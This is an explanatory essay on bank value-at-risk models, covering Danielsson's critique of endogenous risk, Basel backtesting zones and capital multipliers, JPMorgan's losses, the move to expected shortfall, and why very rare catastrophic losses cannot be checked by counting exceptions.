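Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, had argued for years that risk models become less reliable when banks and regulators act on them, even if the spreadsheets contain no mistakes. A risk model that many banks use affects what they buy and sell, and so affects prices, whereas a weather model doesn't affect the weather. His 2002 paper *The emperor has no clothes* argues that statistics from calm periods are therefore a poor guide to a crisis, and that using value-at-risk in regulation may even increase risk.

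Suppose a bank has a 99% value-at-risk limit of $100 million and its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve. When share prices typically move by 1% a day, it can hold about $4.3 billion of shares. If typical movements fall to 0.5%, it can hold $8.6 billion. If a shock then raises them to 2%, the bank's value-at-risk jumps to $400 million, and it has to sell three-quarters of its shares, about $6.4 billion, to get back under the limit.

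One bank could probably buy in calm times and sell after a shock without much effect on the market. If every large bank follows the same value-at-risk rule, they all buy and sell together. Their sales push prices down and make them more volatile, which raises everyone's value-at-risk again and forces further sales. The model is based on price data from times when banks were not rushing to sell, so it has no data on what happens when its own output makes them do so. Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk because it comes from the behaviour of people inside the financial system.

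In *Perceived and actual risk* (2022), Danielsson writes that as prices rise steadily in a bubble, models forecast less and less risk even though the danger of a crash is growing. The forecasts rise sharply only once the crash has begun. He considers modelled and actual risk to be negatively correlated, which would make the forecasts worse than useless as a warning. That seems too strong as a general rule, since value-at-risk does distinguish a portfolio of government bonds from one of volatile shares, but it is more convincing as a description of the years before a crisis.

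Value-at-risk is hard to forecast even for a single stock. In *The myth of the riskometer* (2009), Danielsson reports that his forecast for IBM, which he thought was about the easiest one to make, was accurate only to within about 30%. *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2017) found that different models give similar forecasts in calm periods and increasingly disagree when markets are in trouble. A bank that compared several models in a quiet year might therefore take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

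Traders can also exploit the way value-at-risk is defined. A position that makes a small profit on 99.5% of days and loses $5 billion on the rest adds nothing, on its own, to a 99% value-at-risk, because the loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days. A trader close to the limit has a reason to prefer such positions. In the terms used earlier for training targets, value-at-risk doesn't respond to every kind of failure, so pressure to lower it can move risk into losses it doesn't measure.

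### Counting exceptions

Regulators address much of this by comparing value-at-risk with actual losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced a backtesting rule. Under it, a bank counts how many times in the last 250 trading days its daily loss exceeded that day's one-day 99% value-at-risk. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should have 2.5 of them on average.

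The number of exceptions affects how much capital the bank needs. Under the rules, the bank starts with a ten-day value-at-risk, which it may get by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten. It then averages the ten-day figure over 60 days and multiplies the average by a factor that depends on the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
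| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

A bank with an average one-day value-at-risk of $100 million has a ten-day value-at-risk of $316 million, and its capital charge is about $950 million in the green zone and $1.26 billion in the red zone.

The zones allow for bad luck. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of reaching the yellow zone in a given year but only about a one in 4,000 chance of reaching the red. The test is worse at catching moderate errors. If losses exceed a model's figure on 2% of days instead of 1%, the model still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

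Larger errors are easy to detect. If losses follow a bell curve and a model reports half the correct 99% figure, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days. The model should reach five exceptions in about two months and ten in about four. A regulator could detect the problem without finding the spreadsheet error or knowing the traders' motives.

The multiplier alone would be too weak a penalty. A bank that reported half its correct value-at-risk and ended up in the red zone would have a charge of 4 × $158 million, or $632 million, a third less than with the correct figure. The red zone is unpleasant because regulators presume the model is faulty and can make the bank replace it.

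The test would also have been slow for JPMorgan. Its faulty model was in use for only about 70 trading days, during which the portfolio tripled. Backtesting also needs an accurate record of losses, because a model appears to pass if traders understate them. In July 2012 the bank reduced its first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted the values its traders had given their positions. A test of the whole bank can also miss a faulty model in one office, because gains elsewhere may offset that office's losses.

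### The size of the worst losses

If a bank's value-at-risk is $100 million, a loss of $101 million and a loss of $5 billion each count as one exception. JPMorgan had two exceptions in the last quarter of 2024, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*. That number was unremarkable, since an accurate model would have at least two in about one quarter in eight. But one of the losses was 262% of the bank's value-at-risk, a ratio as high as that of a breach during the Covid-19 pandemic. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss of that size would happen about once in seven million years.

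Goldman Sachs had an even more extreme experience in 2007, when its chief financial officer said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", according to an article on VoxEU. Under a bell curve, the probability of one such day is about 10^(−138), so the bank had presumably greatly underestimated its standard deviations. The article suggests that this is common because models use too few years of data and market behavior can change abruptly within those years.

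The Basel Committee has since replaced value-at-risk in its capital formula with expected shortfall (also called conditional value-at-risk), which is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. The new rules use the worst 2.5% of days and base the figure on a period of market stress. If losses follow a bell curve, expected shortfall is almost the same as 99% value-at-risk. For a position with a small chance of losing $5 billion, it is far higher than value-at-risk, so traders gain less by moving losses into the tail.

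Regulators still backtest value-at-risk, because counting exceptions is much simpler than checking an average of a few extreme losses. They now test each trading desk as well as the whole bank. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level loses permission to use its own model. This rule would have made a case like JPMorgan's easier to detect.

The change is still incomplete in 2026. Canada and Japan switched in 2024. The EU decided in 2025 to wait until January 2027. The UK also planned to start then, but to give banks that use their own models another year. US regulators proposed the change in 2023 but decided to rewrite the proposal after banks objected. American banks still faced penalties based on value-at-risk in 2025, and JPMorgan received one that year, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* (2025). The bank's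 trading assets had reached a record $888 billion that June.

Expected shortfall gives no protection when the model behind it is based only on data from calm markets. In slides for a 2023 talk, *The Illusion of Control*, Danielsson points out that it was among the measures that made the financial system look safe in 2003, when banks were starting to make the decisions that led to the 2008 crisis.

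### Losses too rare to count

Backtesting works for ordinary trading losses because they exceed the bank's 99% value-at-risk figure in public several times a year, and the bank survives them. If the market changes or a trader finds a way around the model, losses exceed the figure more often and the regulator raises the bank's capital charge. The bank can then correct the model until the 99% is meaningful again.

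JPMorgan had another measure in 2012 that couldn't be tested through such repetition. Its comprehensive risk measure estimated how much the credit portfolio might lose in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. Early that year the estimate rose to $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office called it "garbage", and the portfolio went on to lose $6.2 billion. The closeness of the two figures doesn't establish that the estimate was accurate. A loss that large might have had a one in 1,000 chance, as the measure implied, or a one in ten chance, given how the office was trading. Backtesting couldn't have settled this, because it would have needed thousands of years of results from the same kind of portfolio.

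The evidence is even weaker for a catastrophe. Suppose one model puts its probability at one in a million per day and another at one in 10,000. Over 250 days, the first implies a 99.98% chance that nothing happens and the second a 97.5% chance. A year without a catastrophe favours the first model by a factor of only about 1.025, even though the two estimates of daily risk differ by a factor of 100. A regulator could pool results from many systems, as bank supervisors do with many banks, but only if the systems fail separately and the others survive when one fails. Raising the multiplier after the first exception would be too late if that exception is the catastrophe.
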